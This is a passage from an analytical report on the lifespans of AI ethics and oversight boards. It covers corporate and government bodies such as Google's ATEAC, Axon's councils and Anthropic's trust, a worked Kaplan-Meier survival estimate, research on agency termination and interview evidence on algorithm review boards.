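| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council | 2016 | December 2022 | Dissolved | Twitter | No | None | None known |
| DeepMind's health panel | February 2016 | November 2018 | Reorganisation | DeepMind | No | Its own budget, from DeepMind | Two reports |
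| Axon's AI ethics board | April 2018 | June 2022 | Resignations | Axon, then also the members | No | None known | Several reports |
| New York City's task force | May 2018 | January 2020 | Planned expiry | The mayor | No | None known | One report |
| Google's ATEAC | 26 March 2019 | 4 April 2019 | Dissolved | Google | No | None known | None |
| Meta's Oversight Board | January 2021 (first decisions) | Active | | Meta at first, then the board and its trust | Over individual posts | A trust, paid by Meta | More than 200 decisions |
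| Axon's Ethics and Equity Advisory Council | September 2022 | Active | | Axon | No | None known | One report of its own, then a joint one |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Active | | Anthropic at first, then the trustees | Elects directors | None known | Commentary in a company report |
| UN advisory body on AI | October 2023 | September 2024 | Planned expiry | The Secretary-General | No | None known | Two reports |
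| Homeland Security's AI board | April 2024 | January 2025 | Dissolved | The department's secretary | No | None known | One framework |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | May 2024 | Active | | OpenAI's board, now its Foundation | Can halt releases | None known | None required |
| OpenAI's Expert Council | October 2025 | Active | | OpenAI | No | None known | None known |
| UN scientific panel | February 2026 | Active | | The General Assembly | No | None known | Annual report |

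Apart from the Oversight Board, the bodies with the most power publish the least. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the trustees wrote the two-page closing commentary, and the company wrote the rest about itself.

### Estimating survival from unfinished lives

Axon's current council has run for about 51 months. It is still operating, so statisticians would call its lifespan censored, meaning that its age today is only a minimum.

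Estimates of how long these bodies last will be too low if they leave out the active bodies or treat each active body's age in December 2026 as its full lifespan. For example, only two of the five bodies that ended unexpectedly on a known date had lasted three years, which suggests a three-year survival rate of 40%, but that figure excludes the bodies that have done best.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, uses each active body for as long as anyone has been able to observe it. The estimated chance of lasting beyond time t is

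S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every ending up to time t

Here d is the number of bodies that end at a given age, and n is the number still running and under observation just before that age. A censored body counts towards n until it reaches its present age and then drops out without lowering S(t).

New York's task force and the UN advisory body expired as planned when they had finished their work, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted otherwise. They can drop out of n on the day they expired, as censored bodies do. DeepMind's safety board is excluded because it has no known end date. Of the remaining thirteen bodies, five ended unexpectedly, two expired and six were active in early December 2026.

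| Age in months | Body that ended | n | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Google's ATEAC | 13 | 12/13 | 0.92 |
| 9 | Homeland Security's AI board | 12 | 11/12 | 0.85 |
| 33 | DeepMind's health panel | 6 | 5/6 | 0.71 |
| 50 | Axon's AI ethics board | 4 | 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 72 to 83 | Twitter's council | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between the second and third rows, n falls from 12 to 6. The Homeland Security board drops out, as do the UN panel and OpenAI's two bodies, which are not yet 33 months old, and the two temporary bodies, which expired. Anthropic's trust drops out before month 50.

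The estimated chance of lasting three years without an unplanned ending is therefore 71%, well above the 40% from the first shortcut. Counting planned expiry as an ending too lowers the three-year estimate to 56% and the 50-month estimate from 53% to 42%.

S(t) ends at zero because Twitter's council was the only body observed at that age, and it closed. This does not mean that every such body closes within seven years. The result also depends on the start date used for the Oversight Board. If that date is the September 2019 charter and not the first decisions, the Oversight Board has already lasted longer than Twitter's council did. The last step then includes two bodies, only one of which closed, so S(t) falls to 0.26 instead of zero.

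These numbers only illustrate the method and don't predict how long the next AI board will last. All thirteen bodies were included because they are well known, several of them for collapsing in public. Even a random sample of thirteen would be very small, and the usual 95% margin of error around the 50-month figure would run from about 15% to 90%.

### How often government bodies end

Political scientists have much larger samples of government agencies. In the 1970s, Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that they rarely died. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives his figure as 15% of the 1923 agencies gone after fifty years. But an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would have appeared on neither list, so the comparison missed many short-lived agencies. A study of AI boards that started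 from a list of those active today would also miss short-lived ones.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this by following every agency in the US government's official manual that began between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but it works out at 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, place and function, even if some of its staff carried on elsewhere. By that rule, DeepMind Health would count as having ended when the Streams team moved to Google.

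Lewis also estimated what raised or lowered an agency's risk of ending in a given year:

- Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation raised the risk by about 67%.
- A switch from one party's complete control of the White House and Congress to the other's more than tripled it.

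The Homeland Security board and New York's algorithms officer both fit this pattern, since they existed because of executive orders and ended under a new administration. But Lewis excluded bodies that only gave advice, so his figures don't apply directly to the board.

Boin and colleagues tested whether design affected the lifespans of 63 federal organisations that began in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All began under the same president, with the same party in control of Congress and during the same economic crisis, so differences in their lifespans are easier to attribute to design. By the Kaplan-Meier estimate, their chance of lasting ten years was slightly over half. Nineteen lasted five years or less, while twenty lasted at least fifty. The eight that began by executive or departmental order averaged 8.5 years, against 31.3 for the rest. Of those that closed, 83% did so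 under a Democratic president and Congress, the same party that had created them. They conclude that an organisation's original design matters, but in different ways at different ages.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that a new agency's risk of being ended rises at first and falls later, because politicians end an agency only after they have learned something about it. ATEAC is an exception, since its critics needed to know only who its members were.

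### The two-year rule for federal advisory committees

*Termination of advisory committees*, a section of the U.S. Code, ends a federal advisory committee after two years unless the president or official who set it up renews it, or an act of Congress gives it a different lifespan. Each renewal lasts two more years. In September 2023, President Biden renewed 37 committees at once, until the end of September 2025.

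A committee with an end date closes unless someone decides it is worth keeping, whereas a corporate board without one can stay on a website for years after the company stops consulting it. The disadvantage of an end date is that a government can get rid of a committee by doing nothing. According to the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*, the Secretary of Commerce ended fourteen committees in February 2025 on the ground that they had fulfilled their purposes. Four more ended that September because nobody renewed them. Anyone calculating survival rates would have to decide whether to count those four as expired or as closed by the government.

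Before 2025, these committees were fairly rarely closed. There are about 1,000 of them, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* (2025) reports that an average of 39 a year had ended since 1997, while 47 a year began. That is about 4% a year, and if every committee faced the same risk, roughly two-thirds would last a decade. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the government closed about 160, or 15%, almost a third of them against the advice of the agencies that oversaw them. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes a patient who had served on a long COVID committee for only a few months when she received an email ending it "effective immediately".

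Earlier presidents had also made deep cuts. In 1993 President Clinton told every department to end at least a third of the committees that no statute required. Committees created by statute have some protection against such orders. Congress created more than 580 of the current committees, and agencies cannot close many of those on their own.

There is no equivalent register of companies' ethics committees, so the list of thirteen bodies comes from news coverage and the companies' announcements.

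### What people inside review boards say

Some evidence about less famous corporate boards comes from people who work with them. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, contacted 35 people who build, use or evaluate AI systems and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. The participants came from companies, universities, governments and nonprofits. Eight had an algorithm review board, an internal committee that examines an organisation's AI tools and other algorithms before or during their use. All four interviewees in health care had one, as did both at financial companies.

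Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead. One of them required a unanimous vote, one a majority and two a consensus, and on the fifth the co-chairs decided. The other three boards, one each in government, the technology industry and health care, did not have this power. A finance board might approve a low-risk model almost instantly but take up to a month over a complex one. In one health organisation, the full process could take more than a year if a tool had to work with electronic patient records.

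Ten participants said that a good fit with an organisation's existing governance helped oversight of AI succeed. Banks, for example, already had staff who checked the risks of financial models, so a review board could join a process that everyone knew they had to follow. Six participants named support from leaders, and three of them considered it the most important factor. Six also mentioned developers' willingness to take part, and six mentioned an existing habit of dealing with regulation. The most common difficulty was the conflict between oversight and profit, which thirteen participants raised. Several said that responsible AI work costs money because it slows development.

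Outside councils may have struggled partly because they weren't built into how companies develop products. ATEAC had no fixed place in Google's product reviews, while Axon's ethics board did better once its meetings followed the company's development timetable. However, tying a board closely to a company's process can also make it less independent.

The participants described what they believed had helped, and Hadley and colleagues did not compare the boards' results. They recruited some participants through a conference on fairness and accountability in AI, who may have been unusually sympathetic to oversight. They also chose technical staff over executives, who might have described leadership differently. Very few participants could say how to tell whether a board was working. Some boards counted their reviews or approvals, and one in finance judged itself by the absence of public failures,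 although a board with nothing to do could also meet that standard.

### Why durable designs are hard to identify

The three bodies with binding power in the survival calculation are all still running, after a combined total of about 12 years. The purely advisory bodies had five unplanned endings in a combined total of about 23 years. At that rate, two or three unplanned endings would be expected in 12 years. The difference is noticeable, but there are several reasons not to attribute it to binding power.

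Bodies that end quietly go unrecorded. DeepMind's safety board also had binding power on paper, and it is missing from the comparison only because nobody outside the company knows when it stopped. If it were included, one of the four bodies with such power would have disappeared without a public explanation. Official records can also understate how many bodies have stopped working. Bloomberg Law found that, besides the committees formally ended in 2025, many others had stopped meeting or had no members left. About a dozen of the committees without members belonged to the Department of Homeland Security.

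Newer bodies have also had less time to fail. OpenAI's committee is about two and a half years old, younger than DeepMind's health panel was when it ended, and has held its current position in the Foundation only since October 2025. The Kaplan-Meier method allows for a short observation period, but it assumes that a young body will later face much the same risks as older bodies did at that age. Anthropic's trust now has to work with public shareholders. The earlier boards' records can't help predict how that will go, because none of those boards elected a company's directors.

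Companies that accept constraints may differ in other ways from those that do not. Anthropic's founders wanted a body that could outvote them, at least until the stock listing, and would probably have treated an advisory council with more respect than most companies do. If the trust lasts, that could be because of its powers or because of the founders. OpenAI's committee is a slightly better test of whether powers help a body last, since two attorneys general insisted on them.

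Researchers could reduce this last problem by comparing bodies with similar origins, as Boin and colleagues did. Axon offers the closest comparison, because it has had two advisory bodies under the same chief executive. Its present council recently became older than its ethics board was when most of the board's members resigned. Neither body has had binding power, but they differ in membership, leadership and written rules, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

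### Lasting without having an effect

Axon's two bodies also show why longevity is a poor measure of success. The ethics board won a six-year halt to face recognition before it broke up. The council that replaced it has had no public dispute with Axon, but its survival doesn't show whether its members are getting good results in private or rarely object.

A sponsor can also keep a body in name but replace its members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed others, some with a history of scepticism about vaccines. A judge later temporarily blocked the new appointments. The committee never formally ended. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026), which reprints an analysis from Nature, gives this example and reports that the health department's committees held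 91 open meetings in 2025, against an average of 255 a year over the previous decade. More than a quarter of the committees had gone, but open meetings fell by almost two-thirds, so counting closures alone would miss much of the change.

Oversight bodies with formal authority can still face intervention from above. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, an interview study of committees that review health research in Tanzania, including studies that use AI, found that members valued their independence and mix of professions. But one member said that higher authorities sometimes intervened in approvals that the chair and secretary were supposed to sign.

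*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. The paper compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and attributes the problem to competition, which leaves less time for review and makes it harder for reviewers to take a concern to someone who can act on it. The explanation is plausible, and participants in Hadley and colleagues' study described similar pressures. But Frimpong worked from company documents and published reports, which seldom show what a committee said before a decision. All four companies also face intense competition, so the comparison cannot show whether oversight would have been stronger without it.

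Short-lived bodies can also achieve something, as DeepMind's health panel and the UN advisory body both did in under three years. To compare them fairly with longer-lived bodies, researchers would need to know how often each one objected and what its sponsor did next.
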